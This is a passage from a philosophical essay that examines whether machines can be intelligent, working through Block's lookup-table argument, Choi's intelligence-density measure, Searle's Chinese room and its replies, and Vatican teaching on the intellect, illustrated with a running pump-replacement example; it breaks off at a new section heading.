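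If intelligence comes in degrees, it is hard to say which things have none. The philosopher John Searle remarked that even water flowing downhill could be said to seek the line of least resistance ingeniously. A defender of degrees can exclude the water because it has no alternative action that it fails to take and no sensor that could mislead it, as dry ice can mislead the thermostat's. But this minimum is very low. The thermostat meets it, and calling the thermostat slightly intelligent means little more than that it responds to a reading.

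The other reply is that intelligence requires breadth and learning, as premise 3 does. The three cases then come out differently.

| | Weighs unreliable evidence | Range of problems | Changes its rule after seeing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | One | No |
| Filtering controller | Yes | One | No, it revises only its estimate |
| Bacterium | Yes, by comparing counts over time | A few | Not in the steering described here |

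This reply excludes all three. The controller comes closest, since each reading changes what it does next, but it would keep using the same weights even if they left the house cold every night. A controller that adjusted its weights in response would be learning, though still only about one room. A drawback of the reply is that someone has to say how much breadth is enough, and no natural line separates a controller for one room from one for a whole factory.

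The two replies are compatible. Decision-making can come in degrees while people reserve the word "intelligent" for things well up the scale, as they do with "tall". This handles the simple cases reasonably well. But breadth and learning, as described so far, are still matters of what a system does, so requiring them doesn't exclude a machine that does everything but works in a stupid way.

### A stored answer for every conversation

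In 1956, John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued that a definition of thinking must involve how a machine arrives at its responses. McDermott (2013) quotes them in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* and credits McCarthy with the first mention, a casual one, of a machine that merely looks up its answers.

The philosopher Ned Block built a full argument around this machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against the best definition of intelligence he could construct from Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

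1. Suppose that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type.
2. In an hour, people can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences.
3. A large and clever team, with enough time and money, could in principle list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies convincing, the team could write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
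4. A simple machine could store the list. When the judge types sentence A, it finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.
5. For an hour, this machine can reply sensibly to anything. By the definition in step 1, it is intelligent.
6. But all it does is match strings. In Block's words, it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
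7. So the definition is wrong. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block calls the conclusion *psychologism*. Step 1 refers to a capacity because a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, can be intelligent without giving intelligent replies. The usual counterexamples to behaviourism, the view that mental states are just ways of behaving, therefore don't work against this definition.

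The argument depends mostly on step 6, and a critic might say that this step only stipulates a new meaning for "intelligent". Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board, a trick he read about in a comic book. Anyone who discovers this stops treating the moves as evidence of Jones's talent. They can do so without changing what "intelligent" means, because we already consider how people produce their answers when we judge their intelligence.

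Block expects that an intelligent machine, if anyone builds one, will have mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he says that its intelligence would then be its own rather than its programmers'. In the lookup machine, by contrast, a programmer thought of each joke. But if the same list had come about by a cosmic accident, without any programmers, Block would still call the machine unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary.

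Block's argument applies to more than conversation. He argues that a creature with senses as coarse as newspaper photographs could be intelligent, and that such senses can deliver only finitely many different inputs in a given time. A robot with such senses could therefore have a stored response to every possible sequence of inputs in that time.

In the pump problem, the engineer could list every possible record of up to ten pumps, such as "sound, sound, faulty", and write next to each one whether to leave or replace an untested pump. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,047 such records, counting the empty one. A clerk who only looks up the current record will replace untested pumps at first and start leaving them after the third sound pump. If faulty pumps then start to appear, the clerk will switch back whenever the engineer would. The engineer worked out all these changes beforehand,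 but to an observer the clerk seems to learn from the tests. Adding "and learns" to a purely functional definition of intelligence therefore doesn't exclude lookup tables.

### Too large to exist

The pump table would fit in a notebook. Block's would not. For a conversation of only 300 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number of possible strings is

10,000^300 = (10^4)^300 = 10^1200.

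The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Most possible strings are gibberish, but even the sensible ones far outnumber the atoms. Block considers an hour's conversation of 100 sentences and supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful options for each sentence, which gives 10^1500 strings.

He suggests ways to shrink the list. The machine needs only one reply to each remark, so the team can arrange the conversations as a tree in which only the judge's words add branches. If the judge types half of the 300 words, the number of conversations falls to 10,000^150 = 10^600. If everyone also keeps to Basic English, a simplified vocabulary of 850 words, it falls to 850^150, or about 10^439, which is still hopelessly large.

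Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a machine could keep up a conversation by looking up stored replies. His assumptions favour the machine. English is fairly predictable, so he allows only 5 bits of information per word. People speak about 200 words a minute, and the number of conversations to store doubles with every extra bit, so it doubles nearly 17 times a second. He lets the machine store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube so small that physicists doubt whether smaller lengths mean anything. Even then, a store the size of the universe would hold only enough for a 37-second conversation. Because a signal also has to cross the store before the conversation ends, the limit falls to about 27 seconds, or some 90 words. At a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, a store one mile in radius would last less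 than 6 seconds.

So no machine of this kind will ever get through an hour's test. Block's main answer is that it doesn't have to, because the definition in step 1 is a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a single imaginable exception refutes such a claim. He adds that physics might allow the machine if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible and a tape could hold unlimited information. This second answer is weak, and Block later conceded that his machine is "only logically possible, not physically possible" (quoted in Proudfoot 2020, *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*).

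The first answer works against premise 2 as stated. Under that premise, intelligence requires only the ability to do certain things, so an imaginable thing that has the ability but isn't intelligent counts against it. A defender can retreat to the more modest claim that anything in the actual world that decides well over a wide enough range is intelligent. Block's machine is not a counterexample to this claim, because it can't exist in the actual world. The modest claim is usually all that matters to someone who has to judge a real program.

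Anyone who appeals to physical limits here concedes that it matters how a system produces good answers, because those limits rule out only one way of producing them. Block makes this point in reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, where each extra step multiplies the work. Block replies that the amendment is already a condition on what goes on inside the system. He also finds it unclear whether the system must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it. If it must avoid it, human brains might fail, since they may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a cleverly shortened lookup table might pass a short test.

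McDermott, also a computer scientist, attacks step 6 instead. He imagines that cognitive science one day produces a program that works as a human mind does. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing calculations with stored results, and software can do this automatically. Carried far enough, this process would turn the program into Block's table without any team inventing Aunt Bertha's replies. McDermott thinks the table would then be an optimised version of the program, with the same intelligence and a shorter lifespan. He suggests that people find it stupid because they look at the trivial program that searches the table and ignore the table as a whole.

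This is a fair warning about intuition, since a reader who pictures a filing cabinet isn't picturing anything like 10^1200 entries. It is less persuasive as a defence of the table, because something would have to fill in the entries by working out what the original program would do in every possible conversation, and one would expect the thinking to happen there. The pump table is small enough to check. The engineer reasoned about fault rates when she wrote it, and the clerk who reads it does not. Even if the engineer's reasoning survives in the table, it is hard to say what the clerk gains from it besides the answers.

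The article *Behaviorism and psychologism* offers another reply, agreeing that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributing this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. It is difficult to defend such a reply, because it must identify a flaw in the behaviour that a better table couldn't repair. Block considers the objection that the machine couldn't discuss the latest news, and answers that Robinson Crusoe couldn't either, though he is still intelligent.

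### Intelligence per bit

Block admits that he can't say much about what his machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of processing and suggests that it may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), Kang-Sin Choi of Ewha Womans University tries to put a number on something similar. Choi defines the *intelligence density* of a system S as

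I(S) = log N(S) / C(S).

N(S) is the number of independent outputs that the system can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one gives almost no help in describing the other. The river therefore has roughly one independent output, because water flows down a slope of 31 degrees much as it flows down one of 30. C(S) is the length in bits of everything needed to specify the system, including its program and stored data.

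Choi illustrates the measure with multiplication. A table of stored products takes about 7 bits per product, while the method taught at school takes about 800 bits in total, 700 for the single-digit table and 100 for the carrying rules. There are 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 6.6n.

| Digits in each number | Density of the stored table | Density of the school method |
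|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6/700 = 0.0095 | 6.6/800 = 0.0083 |
| 2 | 13.3/70,000 = 0.00019 | 13.3/800 = 0.017 |
| 3 | 19.9/7,000,000 = 0.000003 | 19.9/800 = 0.025 |
| 100 | Practically zero | 664/800 = 0.83 |

Choi prints 0.00005 for the two-digit table, apparently a slip in the division. For single digits, the table scores slightly higher than the method, which includes carrying rules it doesn't yet need. After that, every extra digit makes the table a hundred times longer, while the method stays the same length. Choi says that a system *knows* a domain if its description stays fixed while the number of independent outputs grows without limit, and merely memorises it if the description grows with the number of outputs.

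Block's machine scores low for the same reason. For conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, Choi counts 10^400 stored responses of about 1,300 bits each, or roughly 10^403 bits. Dividing the logarithm of the number of responses, about 1,300, by that total gives a density of around 10^(−400). The pump table also grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each extra pump. At 300 pumps it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, while the engineer would still need only two running counts and a fraction to compare them with.

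The formula does not refer to material. A method for multiplying has the same description whether someone writes it on paper, builds it from relays or learns it by heart, so it gets the same score. Choi's proposal is therefore a process condition, since it distinguishes between two systems that give identical answers and does not depend on what either is made of.

The exact score depends on the level at which one describes the system. In Choi's example, one can describe a brain by its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and count sentences as its outputs, or describe it by its molecules and count the ways its proteins fold. Choi treats these as two different systems, although the brain is the same. Even for a computer, storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the length of the description and doubles the density. A single figure comparing a person with a program would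 therefore mean little. But changes such as doubling the length of the description don't affect whether the density keeps growing as the problems get larger.

The growth test also depends on what counts as part of the system. A person needs more paper to multiply longer numbers, but Choi counts the rules and reasonably leaves out the blank paper. Choi also counts stored data, because using paper that already had the answers on it would be cheating. The distinction is harder to draw for a system that writes notes from its own experience and uses them later, as a learner does.

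Without the growth test, the measure gives odd results. Choi assigns a density of 0.25 to a single logic gate, a circuit that combines two binary signals into one. A brain scores far lower in any one domain because its description is so long. A thermostat would presumably score about as high as the gate, since it has two outputs and a very short description. Choi accepts such rankings and relies on the growth test to separate the brain from the gate, because only the brain can take on larger problems. But the growth test also implies, oddly, that an adding circuit that needs more hardware for longer numbers computes sums without "knowing" addition, even if it never makes a mistake.

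Two omissions matter more for the machine in dispute. The formula doesn't measure whether the outputs are correct, so a system that generalises confidently to the wrong answers can score as high as one that gets them right, and Choi concedes that a truly random source technically passes. The proposal also leaves out how a system acquires or changes its rules, so a program that learnt nothing after it was built could still "know" its domain. Choi suggests that Legg and Hutter's measure covers this. Density therefore can't replace the requirement to decide well and learn. It is more useful as an additional check that good decisions come from something more compact than a list of them.

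### The observer's share

Turing questioned the assumption behind all of this, that intelligence is a fact about the system. In a 1948 report, he wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict what it does, we are little tempted to call it intelligent. One person might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not.

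Turing had tried something like this. He described a poor chess player who sits in one room and receives moves from another, where either a second poor player or a "paper machine" (a person following written rules) chooses them. Turing wrote that the first player may find it quite hard to tell which he is facing.

Proudfoot builds a theory from these remarks by comparing intelligence with colour. On one account of colour, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. On her reading of Turing, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game where the questions may cover almost anything. This explains why Turing's test measures whether the interrogator is fooled, when someone interested only in behaviour could give the machine a series of tasks.

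The words "in the actual world" are meant to exclude Block's table. They fit what Turing said in a 1952 broadcast, when the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that a machine could find the best move in chess by analysing every variation, but that this would take thousands of millions of years. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty. Yet he also accepted Newman's description of the test as one in which nobody may go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method. Requiring speed therefore rules out some methods, as a process condition would, but without anyone inspecting how the machine works.

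Proudfoot's reading is well supported by the texts, but it doesn't follow that intelligence itself depends on the observer. The 1948 sentence is about what we *regard* as intelligent, and it gives the object's properties equal weight. People can also be poor judges. Block describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Given "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block thinks it is silly to make the nature of thought depend on how gullible people are. Proudfoot can correctly answer that a searching conversation on any subject would expose this program, but that suggests the conversation works as a test because it reveals something about the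 program.

Turing observed in 1952 that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, they regard what happens there as "unimaginative donkey-work". When someone objects that a process is "only machinery", the feeling that it is too mechanical to be thought may just come from understanding it. Steering in *E. coli* looks clever until someone explains the tumbles, but the explanation doesn't make the bacterium any worse at finding food.

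That explains away some of the reluctance to call Block's machine intelligent, but not all of it. People still call the engineer's method intelligent after they fully understand it, while the clerk's table seems stupid by comparison, though it is just as easy to follow. The objection to the table is that it has no way of producing the right answer to a case nobody had entered.

### A limit on method, not on material

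Block distinguishes this objection from prejudice about material or design. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He says that refusing to call them intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". His condition rules out at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour but allows many others.

A brain made of neurons can also fail this condition. Block imagines a person with an extraordinary memory who learns by heart a complete set of replies in Chinese, a language he doesn't understand. He might be bright in other ways, but the wit in his Chinese conversation belongs to whoever wrote the replies. He fails the condition for this task, while a relay machine that works out its replies from general principles might meet it.

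It is unsettled how much more the condition should exclude. Block also has doubts about a computer that would imitate someone by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. He thinks that if it imitated a philosopher, it would behave like one without doing philosophy. It doesn't look anything up and might run for years without needing more storage, so we couldn't identify it by its size or density. But Block acknowledges that his case against it is incomplete. He also holds that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, provided that the causal relations among their states mirror those among ours.

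The lookup table is a strong enough counterexample that premise 2 must change. It should now read that intelligence requires no particular inner process, *except* that the system must not merely retrieve answers that something else has worked out. Premise 1 can stay as it was. The antibiotic program's owners can investigate whether it meets the new condition by reading the code or by giving it patients unlike any it has stored, and neither check requires knowing what the computer is made of.

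## The view that a mechanism following a program does not think

Block's lookup table is one bad way of producing good answers, but many people object to programs of every kind. When they say that a machine "only follows its program", they may mean that it does only what its programmers told it to do, that it handles symbols without knowing what they mean, or that it is not a person and only persons have an intellect. People often treat these complaints as one, but a program could surprise its makers and still not understand its symbols. John Searle, the philosopher best known for the complaint about symbols, thought that some machines do think.

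### Doing only what it was told

Lady Lovelace wrote that Babbage's Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing pointed out that she did not write that it could *only* do this; the popular version of her claim added that word. He also thought she had seen no evidence of machines that learn. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital computer that does learn.

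One variant of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he hurried his predictions of what they would do and got them wrong. A critic can attribute such surprises to Turing's state of mind rather than to any merit in the machine. Turing answered that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine. His answer is fair, but surprise is still poor evidence of intelligence, since a roulette wheel surprises people too.

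Turing made a good point about why people expect no surprises from machines. They assume that anyone who knows some facts immediately knows everything that follows from them, so working out the consequences achieves nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good counterexample. In 1977 Kenneth Appel, Wolfgang Haken and John Koch published a computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, which people had failed to prove unaided for more than a century. Mathematicians can't check some parts of the proof without a computer. The three learnt something new from a machine that was following their instructions.

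Learning weakens the objection further. Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play his imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to write the program, provided they discarded nothing. It seemed quicker to him to write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. Its teacher would know little of what went on inside it. Lady Lovelace's remark was about what people know how to order a machine to do, and nobody knew how to order much of what a machine like this would do.

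Turing argued that a machine can learn even if permanent rules describe everything it will ever do, because learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In the pump program, the permanent rule is to add one to a count after each inspection. The temporary rule, which depends on the counts, is either to leave an untested pump or to replace it.

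Suppose two stations install copies of this program, both starting from an estimated fault rate of 2/10. One station finds ten sound pumps, as the engineer did, and its copy starts leaving untested pumps in place. The other finds four faulty pumps among its ten, so its estimate rises to 6/20, or 0.3. The expected cost of leaving a pump in place is then 0.3 × 60 = 18, against 10 for replacing it, so the second copy keeps replacing them. The programmers gave both copies the same instructions, so the difference in their behavior comes from the pumps each station found.

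People supplied the starting counts, the method of learning and how bad each outcome would be, but nobody chooses their own starting point or first way of learning either. Turing wondered whether anyone could be certain that their "original work" was not just the growth of a seed that teaching had planted in them.

The costs assigned to outcomes are harder to dismiss, because they determine what counts as a good decision. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two departments of the Holy See, accepts that modern systems can find solutions their programmers didn't foresee, sometimes by routes that people can't reconstruct. But it holds that these systems ultimately pursue goals that people have given them. This is probably the part of Lady Lovelace's objection that still applies when a machine learns its behaviour. It mainly concerns autonomy, which the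 clerks who worked as computers also lacked. Someone who thinks intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having will require more of a machine than choosing well how to reach them.

### The Chinese room

A program that learns is still a program, so the complaint about symbols applies to it equally. Searle's example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could use stored general information about restaurants to answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, though this isn't in the story. Some people claimed that the machine literally understood the story.

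Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He has rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and they call what he hands back the answers. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and there he knows what the words mean.

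His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A program works on symbols by their shapes alone.
2. A person can follow any such program by hand and give the same answers.
3. Searle follows the Chinese program and understands no Chinese.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.
5. Human brains do produce understanding.
6. So they don't do it just by running a program. They do it through what Searle calls their *causal powers*, which depend on their chemistry and physics.

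*Therefore* a machine that understands must have causal powers equal to the brain's.

Searle uses a more general term, *intentionality*, for what the Chinese symbols lack. A thought or symbol has intentionality if it is about something. To him, the word "hamburger" is about hamburgers, but the Chinese symbol for it is a squiggle. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (meanings).

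Searle's objection, unlike Block's, applies to every program, because a person could carry out its steps without understanding what they are for. But he says that a machine could obviously think, because "We are precisely such machines." He thinks an artificial machine could think too if it were sufficiently like a nervous system. He also allows that Martians with brains made of some other material might have intentionality, and compares this question to whether photosynthesis could work with something chemically different from chlorophyll. People who cite the Chinese room to show that no machine can think have therefore misread it.

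Searle's claim about causal powers is not very informative as it stands. He calls it a trivial consequence of the fact that brains cause intentionality, and he doesn't identify which of the brain's many powers matter, so an engineer wouldn't know which ones to give a machine.

The same room can make decisions about pumps. Suppose the man inside receives slips of paper, each with a square or a circle on it. He keeps two tallies, starting at 2 and 8, and adds one to the first for each square and one to the second for each circle. If six times the first tally is less than their sum, he hands out a cross. Otherwise he hands out a triangle. Nobody has told him that a square means a faulty pump and a circle a sound one, or that a triangle means "replace" and a cross means "leave".

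The man starts by handing out triangles, because 6 × 2 = 12 and the tallies add up to 10. After three circles they add up to 13, so he switches to crosses, exactly when the engineer would, though he has never heard of the pumps. If one pump in ten is really faulty, the switch saves the station an average of 4 per pump.

### The system and the robot

Searle heard the reply at Berkeley that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answers by supposing that the man memorises everything and does the work in his head. The entire system is now inside the man, who still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand it either, because it is just a part of him.

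This last step is doubtful. Suppose the man memorises a chess program in a code that hides what it is about. He can't play chess, and wouldn't know how the pieces move if shown a board. Yet the replies he gives in the code beat strong players. They show an ability to play chess that the man doesn't have in any ordinary sense. So the man's lack of an ability doesn't prove that the system he carries out lacks it too.

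The system also has understanding if understanding is the ability to answer as well as someone who understands. But if understanding requires an awareness of what the words mean, it's hard to see who or what would have that awareness.

Searle also warns that the systems reply would put minds everywhere, because a stomach processes information under some description and so would count as understanding. One answer is that the Chinese system has a record of answering questions correctly, including new ones, which anyone who reads Chinese can check, and a stomach has no such record. Somebody who wanted to treat digestion as answers to questions about hamburgers would have to invent a new code for each answer, so all the understanding would be that person's.

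The picture of a man with a rule book also makes the system look simpler than it could be. If one answer took a billion simple steps and he did one every second without sleeping, he would need almost 32 years to produce it. People's intuitions about what could understand Chinese may not be reliable for a process with that many steps. Searle can fairly reply that more steps, or faster ones, don't obviously give the symbols meaning.

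The robot reply, from Yale, is to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Searle says this concedes that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. This answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because he looks for the understanding in the man. According to the robot reply, the symbols get their meaning from their connections to hamburgers and pumps, and those connections exist whether or not the man knows about them.

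Searle concedes that if a robot's behaviour were just like a person's over a wide range, we would find it rational, "indeed irresistible", to believe that it had intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would give up that belief on learning that a program accounted for all of its behaviour. So he accepts such behaviour as evidence of a mind, and his case for overriding that evidence depends entirely on the Chinese room argument.

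### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle thinks that his opponents confuse simulating a process with having it. A computer can simulate a storm without producing any rain, and he holds that a program could likewise copy every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain without understanding Chinese. To show this, he imagines a man turning valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right Chinese answers come out, but he thinks it absurd to say that the man, the pipes or the two together understand them.

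The comparison with storms works for some processes better than for others.

| Process | What the real one produces | What a simulation produces |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Wet streets | A description of wet streets |
| Digestion | Nutrients in the blood | A description of nutrients in the blood |
| Addition | A sum | The same sum |
| Choosing a chess move | A move | The same move |
| Deciding about a pump | "Leave" or "replace" | The same instruction |

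A program that simulates a careful clerk adding 34,957 and 70,764 will give 105,721, which is the actual sum. In Turing's sample conversation, the witness answers the same problem with 105,621. A program that simulated a careless clerk might also give that answer, and anyone who relied on it would be wrong by 100, just as if a real clerk had made the mistake, so a simulated mistake in arithmetic is no different from a real one.

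A decision is like a sum in this respect, as long as it uses real information and someone can act on it. A simulated engineer in a simulated pumping station doesn't replace any real pumps. But if she gets her figures from real pumps and sends her instructions to a real workshop, the real station gets everything it would get from a human engineer's decision.

Searle also replies that whatever intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. On this view the marks on the screen are a sum only because somebody reads them as numbers. Turing came close to agreeing when he said that a machine's conclusions can be wrong only if its output signals have some meaning attached to them. This seems right about marks on a screen, but it's less convincing when the pump program controls the valves directly and nobody reads anything. People chose the goal of keeping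 the station dry, but if the program leaves too many faulty pumps in place, the station will flood however anyone interprets the symbols.

The point about simulation counts against claims that a program feels or understands something, if feeling and understanding are more like wetness, which simulated water lacks, than like addition, which a simulated calculator really does. It doesn't show that a program's decisions are only imitations.

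### Competence without comprehension

Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Someone who defines intelligence by what a system can do, as Legg and Hutter or Seth do, can therefore accept his entire argument that the room doesn't understand and still call it intelligent.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this combination "competence without comprehension", which means doing something well without understanding what one is doing or why. The phrase fits the gut bacterium that steers towards food and the man who hands out triangles and crosses.

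Searle would not accept such a neat division. He lists learning and action, as well as understanding, among the things that brains can produce and programs by themselves cannot. By his standard, the pump program doesn't literally learn anything about pumps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of intelligence also helps the critic, because it makes "true representation" central to thinking well. If nothing in the room represents anything, then by that definition the room doesn't think and so isn't intelligent.

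But these disagreements, like the proposal to put neurons into the definition, are about which states should be called "learning" and "intelligence", and they don't change any prediction about the pumps.

In ordinary life, lack of comprehension affects competence. A pupil who has learnt a formula by heart gets stuck when the question changes, and a technician who doesn't know what an alarm is for may ignore it at the wrong moment. This is a good practical reason to ask whether the antibiotic program understands what it is doing. Testers can investigate this by giving the program unusual patients, changing the questions and asking it to explain its choices, much as Turing's examiner did with the sonnet. Searle's argument is about a different kind of comprehension, which could be completely absent even if the program passed every such test. He says that he understands English fully, French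 less well and German worse still, but that a computer's understanding is "zero".

People can reasonably care about that kind of comprehension, since someone confiding in a friend wants more than suitable replies. But a hospital that uses a program to choose the right antibiotic loses nothing if such comprehension is all the program lacks.

### Intellect as something that belongs to persons

The Vatican's note objects that the functional definition requires only that a system give appropriate responses, "regardless of how those responses are generated". Block would agree, but a better process inside the machine would satisfy him. In the Vatican's account, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, and a description of any process would leave most of it out.

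The note's account starts with two Latin terms from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. *Ratio* is the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, which must come before argument because an argument needs a starting point. They are two ways the same intelligence works, not separate faculties.

This intelligence also belongs to a being whose body and soul form a single nature. People develop it through their senses, feelings and relationships, and according to the note, they can learn a great deal from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. The note's examples of intelligence include an artisan who sees in raw material a form that others miss, and a friend who knows the right thing to say. Above all, intelligence is open to what is true, good and beautiful for its own sake.

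The Vatican says that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think, so a functional definition of intelligence, which covers only the performance of tasks, is too narrow. In a footnote, it asks people who insist on saying that machines think to make clear that they mean "calculative thinking". In another, it says that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent would remain functional in nature.

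The note also quotes Pope Francis on decisions. He said that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference, while human beings choose and can also decide in their hearts. The pump program's "leave" is a technical choice in this sense. An engineer who signs the order also answers for what happens if the pump fails.

Someone who calls the antibiotic program intelligent can accept much of this. Human intelligence may well include friendship, conscience and delight, which the program lacks. But the Vatican accepts that machines choose between possibilities, rely on statistics and adapt to new situations, which is most of what premise 3 requires. It denies that a system with only these abilities has human intelligence, but one can call the system intelligent in a narrower sense without claiming that it does.

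The real disagreement is over the Vatican's claim that no future performance would make a difference. A reader who doesn't share its theology needs an independent reason to accept this, and *intellectus* may provide one. Someone has to see what matters in a situation before calculation can start, as when a colleague notices that faulty pumps run hot. But if this kind of insight affects what a system can do, broad enough tests will detect it and can show whether machines have it. If it doesn't, the Vatican has to rely on its beliefs about human nature to say who has it.

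The lack of a body can't be the whole reason either, at least within this tradition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Christian orthodoxy perhaps allows that God and the angels think without feelings, and angels have no bodies. Aquinas held that a human soul needs its body to know things in its normal way, but that claim doesn't extend to every possible intellect.

Part of the Vatican's concern is practical. If people treat human and artificial intelligence as nearly equivalent, they may start to value each other for the work they can do, and so value anyone who is ill, old or unconscious less. That is a serious worry about how people might use a definition, but it doesn't show that the definition is false. The note bases human dignity on people's creation in the image of God, not on their skills or achievements. If that is right, even a very capable machine doesn't diminish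 anyone's dignity.

Pope Leo XIV addressed the subject with greater authority in an encyclical, a formal papal letter. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers. The aim of safeguarding people doesn't depend on whether machines are intelligent, since employers could use either kind of machine to treat workers badly.

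Turing had considered a simpler theological objection, that thinking is a function of the immortal soul and that God has given souls only to human beings. He replied that this seems to limit God's power. Surely God could give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, presumably along with a better brain, and the same might be true of a machine. People who built such machines would, like parents, be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". This is a good answer to anyone who says that a thinking machine is theologically impossible, but it gives no reason to believe that God would ever give a machine a soul. Turing, who wasn't much impressed by theological arguments, didn't claim that it did.

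### Brains as mechanisms

A common reply to the claim that a mechanism can't think is that the brain is also a mechanism. Nerve cells work by chemistry and electricity, and none of them understands Chinese or knows what a pump is. If being made of parts that follow physical laws without understanding ruled out thinking, people couldn't think either.

The Vatican would reject the assumption that the brain does all the thinking. It holds that people transcend the material world through the soul, although the soul doesn't normally know anything without the body. Turing compared the search for a mind beyond the mechanism to peeling an onion. People find a mental function they can explain mechanically, say it isn't the real mind, and strip it off to look underneath. They may find the real mind, or they may reach a last skin with nothing in it, in which case the whole mind is mechanical. He admitted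 that this was not a convincing argument, but critics who treat something machines can't yet do as the mark of real thought do risk choosing another function that can be explained mechanically.

Others deny that people are mechanisms because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. A driver can learn to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but may have no rule for when both appear together. Turing agreed that no set of rules for conduct is complete. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A person could lack a complete set of rules and still be subject to laws of behaviour. Failing to find such laws does not show that there are none. Turing had written a small program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its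 next reply from its earlier ones.

Mathematical logic provides a more technical objection. For any digital computer that answers questions, even one with unlimited storage, there are some yes-or-no questions about the behaviour of machines that it will answer wrongly or never answer at all. Some people conclude that the human mind is not a machine of this kind, because it can see the right answer. Turing replied that they had asserted without proof that human minds have no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who outdoes one machine on such a question has outdone only that machine, when another might do better.

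The reply that brains are mechanisms too doesn't refute Searle, because he accepts that they are. He even grants that a brain runs programs, in the sense that anything does if it can be correctly described that way, but he denies that it understands *because* it runs them. The reply shows that some mechanisms think. To show that a program could think, one would also have to show that thinking depends on the pattern of the brain's activity and not on the physical processes that carry it out.

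## The view that intelligence needs a living body or the right material

The claim that the brain's physical processes are essential to thinking can mean either that only something organised like a living body can be intelligent, or that intelligence needs a particular *substrate*. A substrate is the physical material and machinery in which a process runs, such as neurons, relays or silicon chips. Both views contradict premise 1, but they differ on some cases. If explorers met creatures that feed, grow and repair themselves using a chemistry without carbon, someone who requires life could accept them as intelligent, but someone who requires brain tissue would have to reject them, however well they reasoned.

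In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith observes that biology textbooks list what living systems characteristically do without taking much of a stand on which activity or combination of activities amounts to life. So a critic who says intelligence requires life has to name the feature of living things that it depends on. The usual answer is that a living thing makes itself and would die if it stopped.

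### How a cell makes itself

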